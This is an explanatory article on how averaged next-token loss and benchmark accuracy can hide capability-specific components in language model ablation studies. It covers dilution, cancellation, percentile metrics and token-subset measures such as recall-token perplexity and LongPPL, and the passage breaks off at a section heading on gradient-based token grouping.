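# Choosing losses and metrics to find the components behind specific capabilities in language models

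## Language model components and how removing them is scored

Ablation is an experimental method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher removes a part, runs the network again and measures how much worse it performs. In language models, these parts are called components, and they can be attention heads, neurons, layers, experts or directions in the model's internal activations. Researchers usually measure performance by how well the model predicts the next word of ordinary text.

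That measure works well for a component that the model needs everywhere, but much less well for one that only a single ability depends on, because most words in ordinary text don't require that ability. A component is capability-specific if removing it damages one capability much more than others. Engineers who want smaller models need to know about these components before they delete anything, and safety researchers look for them to learn what inside a model produces a particular behaviour.

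### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, a list of numbers that runs from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum after layer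 ℓ like this, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two halves of each layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

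The attention half of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. At a given token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of information from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs are added together. A researcher can therefore delete one head without changing the others in its layer.

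The other half is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and is made up of neurons. *Failure by Interference* (2025) expresses the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + …, where v_i is a fixed vector that belongs to neuron i and m_i is the neuron's activation, a number that depends on the input. Setting m_i to zero removes the neuron. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

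Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, have a made-up example that shows how heads and neurons work together. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Take away either one and the completion fails. (Real models are messier, as they say themselves.)

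Researchers can also remove larger components, such as whole layers. Removing a layer means deleting both its attention half and its MLP half, so that the stream passes through unchanged. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, many layers have several separate MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. A researcher can remove an expert by zeroing its output or by stopping the router from choosing it.

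A component can also be a direction in the stream. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it awkward to study on its own. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that models sometimes represent a concept as a direction spread over many neurons. The concept's strength at a token is then roughly the projection of the stream onto that direction, and subtracting the projection removes the concept.

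Researchers choose which of these units to use. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and individual neurons. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) uses heads and whole MLP blocks, a total of 1,056 components in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters.

### Next-token loss and perplexity

Next-token loss measures how surprising the actual text was to the model. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

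loss = −ln p(next token | all tokens before it)

The unit is the nat. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. Certainty about the right token would cost nothing, and every halving of its probability adds another 0.69 nats. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

L = (loss_1 + loss_2 + … + loss_N) / N

Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have an average loss of 1.39 nats and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity always rises with average loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order on the same text, provided the models use the same tokens.

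Developers train language models mostly by lowering this loss, so it's a natural measure of damage. It can be computed on any text, without labels or human judgement.

### The importance of a component

In its simplest form, ablation sets a component's output to zero while everything else runs as before. The importance of component c is then the rise in loss:

importance(c) = L(without c) − L(with c)

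A large positive value means that the model predicted the text better with the component than without it. A value near zero suggests that the component is dispensable. Negative values also occur in practice, and they mean that the model did better without the component.

The subtraction measures more than the direct effect of the deleted term, because later layers take the altered stream as input and their outputs change too. Keng and Sun rank components only by what each adds directly to the logits, and they acknowledge that this misses whatever a component does through later ones. Zeroing the component and running the model again captures both the direct and indirect effects.

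The formula involves four choices, and changing any of them can change the result. One is which tokens to average over, which might be every token in a text or only a few, such as the answer to a question. Another is which output to score. Loss is based on the probability of the correct token, but a researcher could instead use the logits or count correct answers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate how much these measures can differ: a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

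Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results of this kind apply only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain them, so a component that has no effect on news articles may still have a large effect on computer code. Finally, researchers must choose a replacement for the missing output, such as zero, the component's average output, or its output on a different input.

Many researchers score the damaged model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, instead of or alongside the loss. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. GSM8K has school math word problems, for which the model writes out a solution but only the final number has to match. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of a short everyday passage and picks the real continuation from four options.

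Benchmarks also require a choice of which tokens to score. For their multiple-choice questions, Keng and Sun compare the logits of the option letters at the last position of the prompt and take the highest as the model's answer, so they score each question at a single position. A GSM8K solution can run to a hundred tokens or more, and a mistake in any of several steps can make it wrong.

### The head-pruning studies of 2019

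In May 2019, two groups reported removing a large share of a transformer's attention heads with very little loss in performance. Both worked mainly on machine translation, which is usually scored with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the output overlaps with a human translation. Translation models at the time had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation.

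Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the attention heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. The model had 6 layers with 16 heads per layer and scored 36.05 BLEU when intact. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals raised it. No single removal changed the score by more than 0.53 points. They also tested BERT, a Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed individually with little effect on accuracy.

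They then removed all but the best attention head from one layer at a time. In BERT, this did not significantly change accuracy for any layer. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced to one head without much loss, but doing this to the last layer of encoder-decoder attention lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model at once, they could prune only about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. They chose which heads to prune by ranking them by how sensitive the loss was to a small change in each head's output. They averaged the absolute size of that sensitivity over many examples, because otherwise the examples where a head helped would cancel those where it hurt. So the model needed most of its heads to keep working, even though most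 could be removed individually. Michel and colleagues were careful to call most heads "redundant given the rest of the model".

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed attention heads from English-to-Russian translation models with 48 encoder heads each. Removing 38 heads from a model trained on WMT translation data lowered its BLEU score by 0.15. Removing 44 from a model trained on film and television subtitles lowered its score by 0.25.

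The method explains part of the difference. Voita and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each head and continued training the encoder with a penalty on the number of open gates, so the encoder could adapt as it lost heads. In the smaller models, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The resulting figures therefore show how few heads the encoder needs after further training, not how many were unused in the original. They also pruned only the encoder's self-attention in these runs, and when they put gates on every type of attention, the encoder's self-attention heads were removed first.

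They also found that the heads with recognisable functions were pruned last. Before pruning, they had identified some heads that attended to the adjacent word, some that linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When 17 of the encoder heads remained in the subtitles model, at least one head still performed each of these functions.

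Six years later, *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites both studies as "indicating redundancy", though it also mentions the evidence for specialised heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a different way to read such results. In a simplified mathematical model, with two modified forms of softmax, nearly all heads beyond one per hidden feature of the data could be removed without significant loss. On this account, the number of spare heads depends on how varied the data is. Whether this carries over to large language models is an open question, but it suggests caution about calling a head spare based on tests with only one kind of text.

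Michel and colleagues had raised a similar doubt, noting that their results held only for specific and rather small test sets. They repeated the single-head removals on a second test set for each model, drawn from a different domain, and found that the effects of removing each head correlated at above 0.5 between the two sets. This is some evidence that the results carry over to other domains, but it reveals little about other abilities, since the second sets still tested translation and sentence inference. A head that mattered only for another ability would have looked just as redundant on both sets.

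Researchers still use the same procedure. Keng and Sun, citing Michel and colleagues for the method, zeroed components in Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models picked the right definition of a medical term from five options, and the original model was right 76.1% of the time. Zeroing the 20 components that scored highest for that task, out of 1,056, reduced both models to chance, while removing random components did much less harm. In the other task, deciding whether a term counted as jargon, removing the top-ranked components reduced performance only slightly, about as much as removing random ones.

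Keng and Sun conclude that the definition task relies on a few specialised components and the jargon task on many. They may be right, but the original model got only 58.8% on the jargon task, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy could fall by only 8.8 points before reaching chance, so any decline to that level would have been shallow.

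## How an average over tokens hides a large effect on a few

The loss on a text is an average over its tokens, so the rise in loss after an ablation is the average of the per-token differences between the damaged model's loss and the intact model's. This average is the importance score defined above. It can be small because a component has little effect on any token, or because it has a large effect on very few tokens.

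### Dilution

Capability tokens are the tokens whose prediction requires the capability under study. Let p be their share of a text with N tokens. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by d nats on the average capability token and by e nats on the average token elsewhere. The capability tokens add pN × d to the total rise and the others add (1 − p)N × e. Dividing the sum by N gives

mean change = p × d + (1 − p) × e

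Suppose one token in 500 requires the capability (p = 0.2%), the damage there is 3 nats, and the component has no effect elsewhere (e = 0). Damage of 3 nats is severe enough to cut the probability of the right token from 90% to about 4.5%. But the mean change is only 0.002 × 3 = 0.006 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.6%.

Removing a second component might increase the loss by 0.02 nats on every token. That lowers a probability of 90% to 88%, which hardly anyone would notice in the model's output. Yet the mean change is more than three times that of the first component. An engineer who deletes the lowest-ranked components first would therefore keep the second component and delete the first, which the capability depends on.

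The first component would have to do 10 nats of damage per capability token to draw level. That is close to the worst that plain ignorance can do. A model that guessed uniformly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.8 nats. (A model can do worse still, but only by being confidently wrong.)

The result depends heavily on p. If 5% of the tokens required the capability, as might happen in a collection of worked exercises, the same component would score 0.15 nats and rank far above the other. General text, by contrast, consists mostly of common tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that the 1,000 most frequent tokens make up 64% to 68% of a large sample of web pages. This range covers every tokenizer tested, with vocabularies from about 50,000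 to 256,000 tokens. Frequency is only a rough guide to which tokens require the capability, since a common word can be the answer to a hard question, but an average over such text mostly reflects how well the model predicts common words.

Small effects on other tokens can also hide the effect on the capability tokens. If e were 0.006 nats instead of zero, the mean would double to 0.012, and half of that would be unrelated to the capability.

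### Whether a small average can be detected

A researcher can measure a rise of 0.006 nats with a modest amount of text if they run both models on the same tokens and subtract the losses token by token. Losses vary by several nats from one token to the next because some words are easy to predict and others are nearly impossible. Both models share most of that variation, so the subtraction removes it.

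Suppose that the differences on the other tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The variance of all the differences together is then

0.998 × 0.2² + 0.002 × 3² − 0.006² ≈ 0.058

which is a standard deviation of about 0.24 nats. The standard error, meaning the typical error of a mean over n independent tokens, is 0.24/√n. For a mean of 0.006 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for detection, n has to be (2 × 0.24 / 0.006)², or about 6,400 tokens. That is around ten pages of text. Half of all samples of that size would still fall short of the threshold by bad luck, and passing it four times out of five takes about 13,000 tokens.

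Testing many components at once requires a stricter threshold. Among the 1,056 components that Keng and Sun ranked in Llama-3.1-8B, about 24 would exceed two standard errors by chance even if none had any effect. A threshold of four standard errors would exclude nearly all of these false positives and would require about 26,000 tokens, which still take little compute to process.

Tokens in real text are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a context, and capability tokens tend to cluster. A sample of 6,400 tokens contains about 13 capability tokens on average, but if all 13 come from one page of arithmetic, they are closer to one observation than to 13. A careful researcher would therefore treat documents rather than tokens as the unit of sampling, and would need more text.

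The *Perplexity* page in the documentation of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, has real measurements of this kind. They are for quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, but the statistics work the same way for ablation. On Wikipedia text, a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 6.41 and the 16-bit version had 6.23, each with an uncertainty of about 0.039. Because both versions were scored on the same text, the uncertainty of the difference was only 0.0046. With two unrelated samples of text, it would have been about 0.054, and reaching the same precision would have taken roughly 140 times as many tokens. In another comparison on the page, between two 16-bit number formats, the mean loss rose by 0.0004 nats, with an uncertainty of 0.00009. The 0.006 nats in the example is 15 times that rise.

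Averaging mainly hides how the damage is distributed across tokens. A mean of 0.006 nats could come from 3 nats on one token in 500, from 0.6 nats on one in 100, or from 0.006 nats on every token. Using more text makes the mean more precise, but it doesn't distinguish these cases or change the ranking of components. An engineer could be certain that a component's score is 0.006 and still delete it because other components score higher.

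### Cancellation

The damage can also disappear from the mean altogether. An attention head might raise the probability of names that have already appeared in a text. This helps a lot when the next token is one of those names, but elsewhere it slightly raises the probability of a wrong answer. If removing the head raises the loss by 3 nats on 0.2% of the tokens and lowers it by 0.02 nats on 30% of them, each effect changes the mean by 0.006 nats and the two cancel. Averaging over more text would not reveal the head. Michel and colleagues averaged absolute values in their head rankings for this reason.

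In the results on the llama.cpp page, quantizing Llama 3 8B to 6 bits changed the probability of the correct token by an average of −0.007 percentage points, about the size of the measurement's uncertainty. But the probability fell by at least 16.6 points for one token in a thousand, and rose by at least 13.6 points for another one in a thousand. The largest drop was 68 points and the largest rise was 54.

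Perplexity still rose by 0.35% in this case, because a drop in probability changes the logarithm more than an equal rise does. A drop from 50% to 40% raises the loss by 0.22 nats, while a rise from 50% to 60% lowers it by only 0.18. Average loss is therefore somewhat less likely than average probability to hide these changes, though increases and decreases can still cancel.

Benchmark accuracy can also hide changes, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for both kinds of change when engineers compress a model. Overall accuracy usually moved by 2% or less, while flips could reach 5% or more. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a changed wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. Roughly three times as many wrong answers as right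 ones therefore have to change for the flips to balance. The hidden changes also seem to matter, because the compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in multi-turn dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Across all 1,707, the median share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy.

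Two compressed models can have nearly the same accuracy and still differ on which problems they get right. Singh compared two methods of 4-bit compression on the same 1,000 GSM8K problems and found an accuracy gap of 0.58 points. Going from one model to the other, 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. He chose this comparison as an illustration because it is easy to read, but it is also the most extreme of the eight he ran, so it is not a typical result.

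These percentages come from compressed models, not models with one component missing, so they shouldn't be applied to ablation. Singh's statistical argument does apply. Calling a component dispensable means claiming that the models with and without it are equivalent, and failing to find a difference doesn't establish that. The researcher has to choose a margin in advance and collect enough data to rule out a larger difference. For the 4-bit comparison and a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that this would take 2,730 problems, nearly three times the number tested, and even then the conclusion would cover only the mean.

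### Smooth training curves and sudden drops

The same kind of averaging happens during training. As a language model trains, its average loss falls along a smooth curve that is close to a power law, a regularity known as a scaling law. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at many points during training. The loss on most tokens stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training and then stayed on a lower plateau, rather than following the smooth curve.

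Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each token's loss:

loss_i(t) ≈ after_i + drop_i × [1 − σ(k_i(t − τ_i))]

Here t is the training step, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. The loss starts near after_i + drop_i and ends near after_i. The learning time τ_i is the middle of the drop, and k_i sets how abrupt the drop is. The drop can be negative, because the model gets worse at some tokens as it trains.

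Taking the rate at which this curve falls gives each token a pulse, a bump centred on its learning time. When they lined the pulses up by learning time and averaged them in groups, the groups had nearly the same shape. They could therefore replace every token's pulse with one shared pulse g and write the speed at which the average loss falls as

speed at step t ≈ average over all tokens of g(t − τ_i)

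On this account, the shape of the smooth curve depends mainly on how many tokens have their drop at each point in training. Wang and colleagues call this distribution the learning-time spectrum. The model learns many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, so the spectrum is heavily skewed. When the researchers combined the measured spectrum with the shared pulse, the result closely matched the rate at which the loss fell.

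The experiments took more than 110 training runs. One trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text. Fifty runs varied the amount of text for a model with 290 million parameters, and another 60 varied the model's size, up to 6 billion parameters, with 10 billion tokens each. The reconstruction worked across training steps, amounts of data and model sizes.

A synthetic test supports the idea that the mix of tokens shapes the loss curve. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic expressions at ten levels of difficulty, with the same number of expressions at each level. The model learned the easy levels first and the hard ones last, and the total loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law.

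In the large training run, the model tended to learn tokens from books, papers and general web pages first. It learned tokens from reasoning and question-answering data late, and code last. Rare tokens came later than common ones, as did tokens that the model could predict well only with a long stretch of preceding text. The tokens behind many specialised capabilities are therefore probably among the few learned late, and each contributes little to the total loss. If the loss on 0.2% of the tokens fell by 3 nats at once, the average loss would fall by only 0.006 nats, which is too little to notice on a training curve.

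The evidence is good for the timing of the drops and weaker for their shape. Wang and colleagues compared average pulses for seven types of text and found them almost identical, but averages over many tokens can look alike even when individual tokens differ. They describe the sigmoid as a simple tool for locating the main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

The study also doesn't show which components cause the drops, because Wang and colleagues didn't remove any. The loss on a token may fall because a new attention head formed or because many layers each changed a little, and the loss alone doesn't show which happened. Tokens with the same learning time may also depend on different components. To find out which components matter, a researcher would have to ablate components in versions of the model saved before and after a drop, and measure the effect on the tokens whose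 loss fell.

### Quantiles, thresholds and worst cases

Some summaries of the per-token differences keep more information about rare damage than the mean does. One is a quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which 99% of the differences stay below. Another is the share of tokens on which the damage exceeds some threshold, such as 1 nat. The maximum is the most extreme choice.

The table applies some of these to the two components from the dilution example and the head from the cancellation example, and leaves out random scatter. Values are in nats except in the last column.

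| Effect of removing the component | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Share above 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 3 nats on 0.2% of tokens | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Costs 0.02 nats on every token | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Costs 3 nats on 0.2% of tokens, saves 0.02 nats on 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.2% |

The 99.9th percentile and the threshold both pick out the components that do concentrated damage, including the one with a mean of zero. The 99th percentile misses them, because the damage affects fewer than 1% of the tokens. To choose a quantile, a researcher needs at least a rough idea of how rare the capability tokens are. Choosing a threshold instead requires a guess about how severe the damage will be.

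A circuit is a small set of components that researchers propose as the part of the model that carries out a particular task. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the model still behaves the same on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran this test on three published circuits and used high percentiles and the maximum to examine the inputs with the worst results. They scored each prompt by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of output probabilities has moved and is zero if nothing has changed.

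One of the circuits, from GPT-2 small, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If a prompt has Sean and Tiffany going to the house and stops just before naming the person Sean gives a basketball to, the next word should be "Tiffany". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced the outputs of the components outside the circuit with their outputs on a different prompt. When that prompt had the same place and object as the original, the mean divergence was 0.59 and the median 0.42. The 99th percentile was 2.49, and the maximum was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst cases, the full model predicted the right name and the circuit confidently predicted the wrong one.

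A second circuit, also from GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. Its mean divergence was 0.08 and its maximum was 0.60, so the mean was a fair description of its behaviour on nearly all inputs.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts for the first circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit stay inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when romantic objects appear. If so, the average had hidden components that matter only for certain inputs. The evidence is mixed, though. In their main test, which allowed any other prompt from the task to supply the replacement outputs, four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball, including the very worst. Five of the ten also drew their replacements from the same prompt. With a third circuit, which completes the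 documentation of computer functions, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt. An extreme result can therefore reflect an unlucky replacement as much as the components under test.

Estimating extreme values also takes more data than estimating a mean. A sample percentile may fall below the true one, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many independent samples are needed to bound the true percentile from above. With 1,049 samples, a researcher can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. There is no such guarantee for the maximum, which can only grow as the sample grows, so maxima from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

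On ordinary text, the largest differences in loss often come from tokens that no model could predict well. If the probability of a rare surname falls from 0.01% to 0.001%, the loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats, the same as when the probability of a correct answer falls from 90% to 9%. Only the second change affects what the model can do, but a threshold of 1 nat counts both. Suppose that changes like the first push 0.5% of ordinary tokens over the threshold, while tokens that the model predicts worse because the capability is damaged make up 0.2% of the text. Fewer than three in ten of the tokens over the threshold would then be related to the capability.

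The llama.cpp page suggests comparing the two ends of the distribution. If the gains are about as large as the losses, the change to the model has mostly added noise, and if the losses are clearly larger, the model has become worse. For the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B, one token in a hundred lost at least 19.6 percentage points and one in a hundred gained at least 12.1, so the model became worse as well as noisier. But this check can mislead when a component strongly helps some tokens and strongly hurts others, since its effects would look like noise too. Distinguishing these effects from noise requires knowing what the affected tokens have in common, so some methods select or group the tokens before averaging.

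## Splitting the loss so that one capability becomes visible

The formula for the mean change in loss works for any number of token groups. If one group contains exactly the capability tokens, its mean shows the full damage. In the earlier example, that mean is 3 nats, compared with 0.006 over all tokens.

Sorting the tokens is the hard part, because ordinary text has no labels for what each prediction requires. Researchers have sorted them by visible patterns in the text, how much a longer context improves the prediction, gradients, and the source of the text. Most of this work compares models or follows them through training, and only some of it involves ablation. But the same groups can be used for ablation, since a researcher can score the intact and ablated models on any group of tokens.

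### Tokens that repeat an earlier pair

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) split the loss to find out why some more efficient alternatives to attention predict text slightly worse. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Some models used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which combine information from different positions with fixed filters and need less compute on long texts. The attention models had lower perplexity, but at 360 million parameters the smallest gap was only 0.35 points.

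Arora and colleagues traced most of the gap to associative recall, the ability to reuse an association from earlier in the text. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice and "Tim" comes up again, the next token is probably "Rice". They counted a token as a recall token if it and the token before it formed a pair that had already appeared in the same text and appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can memorise during training. The rule picked out 6.4% of the tokens in a held-out sample of more than 10 million.

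They then computed perplexity separately for the recall tokens and the rest. These are the results for the models with 125 to 169 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap from recall tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
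| H3 (gated convolution) | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
| Convolution without gating | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40.1% |

The last column comes from this formula, where p is the recall tokens' share of the text and both gaps are in nats:

share = (p × gap on recall tokens) / gap on all tokens

For Hyena, the gap on recall tokens is ln(5.00/2.16), or 0.84 nats. Multiplying by 0.064 gives 0.054 nats, slightly more than the overall gap of 0.052, so recall tokens account for the whole difference and Hyena was marginally better than attention on the other tokens. On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the gated convolutions. The convolution without gating was worse on both groups of tokens, so recall tokens account for much less of its gap, even though its recall is by far the worst in the table.

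The overall perplexity barely reflected the size of the deficit. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43.

A split like this shows where two models differ, but not why. Arora and colleagues also added an operation to a convolutional model that acted only at the positions of repeated pairs. Adding it to fewer than 10% of the layers closed more than 80% of the gap in recall. This is good evidence that the tokens selected by the rule have something in common inside the model as well as in the text.

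To use the rule for ablation, a researcher would compare an intact model with a damaged one instead of two architectures. The effect can still be diluted within the group, though. A head that recalls only surnames might matter for one recall token in ten. If removing it raises the loss by 3 nats on those tokens, the mean loss rises by 0.3 nats on all recall tokens and 0.019 nats on the whole text. The increase on recall tokens is 16 times the increase on the whole text, but still only a tenth of the increase on the tokens where the head matters.

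The rule also catches only exact repeats. Arora and colleagues note that models often have to recall something the text first expressed in other words, and those tokens end up in the other group. Some repeated pairs are easy to complete from grammar alone. The rule works as well as it does because recall often leaves a visible trace in the text. Many other abilities don't. For example, an arithmetic answer that takes three steps of reasoning can look just like one the model has memorised.

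### Tokens that need distant context

A researcher can look for tokens that a model predicts much better under one condition than another, instead of looking for a pattern in the text. This approach has worked for long documents, where perplexity is a poor guide to ability. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information. If so, a model can have low perplexity on a long report while hardly using the report's earlier pages.

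Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, first used the LongEval benchmark, where they knew which tokens were the answer. The model has to look up a number in a long list. Most of its reply repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. Fang and colleagues tested two models on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the answer tokens closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it.

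Ordinary documents don't have marked answers. Fang and colleagues therefore used a reference model to compute two scores for each token, one of which compares the full preceding text with only the last K tokens:

long-short difference = ln p(token | full context) − ln p(token | last K tokens)

long-context likelihood = ln p(token | full context)

They kept a token if the difference was above 2 and the log-likelihood was above −2. This means the full context has to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely and give it a probability above 13.5%. K was 4,096 in the main experiments.

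Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 40% with the full context and 2% with the short one. The difference is 3.0 and the likelihood is −0.9, so the token passes. A rare surname whose probability rises from 0.01% with the short context to 0.5% with the full one has a larger difference, 3.9, but its likelihood is −5.3, so it fails. The likelihood condition therefore removes many of the unpredictable tokens that a threshold on loss differences alone would select. On LongEval, the difference alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the likelihood raised this to 98.2%.

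Fang and colleagues then computed perplexity on the selected tokens only and called the result LongPPL. With m key tokens, it is

LongPPL = exp(−(1/m) × sum of ln p(key token | full context))

The probabilities in this formula come from the model under test, not the reference model.

They tested LongPPL on 50 long documents from GovReport, a collection of US government reports, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the reference model. Lower perplexity should go with better performance, so a useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with benchmark scores. LongPPL had correlations of −0.96 with LongBench, −0.86 with LongEval and −0.84 with RULER, which are all long-context benchmarks. The correlations for ordinary perplexity were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. The two measures can also rank models differently. CLEX-7B had a lower ordinary perplexity than Qwen2-7B (4.13 against 4.97) but a higher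 LongPPL (3.70 against 2.99).

These correlations are imprecise because Fang and colleagues list scores for only nine models. With nine independent data points, a correlation of −0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.97. The contrast with ordinary perplexity is still large, and it held up with a much smaller reference model, Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation with RULER depends somewhat on the thresholds: lowering the difference threshold from 2 to 1 weakened it to −0.69, and raising the likelihood threshold from −2 to −1 strengthened it to −0.92.

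Excluding the other tokens altogether was important. When Fang and colleagues instead kept every token and weighted it by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a cap, the correlations weakened to −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17. Dilution by the other tokens probably explains much of this. A token that gains nothing from the long context still has a weight of about 1, and fewer than 10% of the tokens in GovReport had a difference above 2. With a cap of 5, which Fang and colleagues used in a related training method, those tokens could have at most about 36% of the total weight.

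The choice of reference model matters for ablation. LongPPL scores no longer separated good models from bad ones when each model selected its own key tokens. If a model can't use distant text, having that text barely changes its loss on the tokens that require it, so those tokens drop out of its score. In an ablation experiment, a researcher should therefore fix the list of key tokens before removing anything.

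Choosing tokens with the intact model creates a milder problem, because some tokens will pass the likelihood threshold partly by luck, and almost any disturbance to the model will lower their probability. Removing even an irrelevant component could then appear to do some damage. Using a separate reference model to choose the tokens reduces this bias, and removing random components shows how much remains.

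*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that texts with fewer than 10 key tokens often gave unstable results, with occasional spikes to extremely large values, and leaves such texts out. This instability is unsurprising because each token has more weight in the mean when there are fewer of them. If one of five key tokens has a loss of 10 nats, it adds 2 nats to the mean and multiplies the perplexity by 7.4. Among 100 key tokens, it would raise the perplexity by only about 11%.

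LongPPL can also be a worse predictor than ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures that might predict which styles of written-out reasoning work best for Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while LongPPL had 0.60 with K set to 64 and 0.62 with K set to 256. The likely reason is that the reasoning fitted well within the short context, so few tokens depended on long-range information. Selecting tokens for one capability discards information about others, and that information was useful for this prediction.

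*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that in almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict when the context doubled in length, and this share was always higher than the share that became harder. That count includes tiny improvements, while Fang and colleagues' threshold admits only large ones, so it is compatible with their finding that few tokens depend on distant text. LongPPL could therefore miss a component that uses distant text to make many predictions slightly better.

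### Tokens with similar gradients

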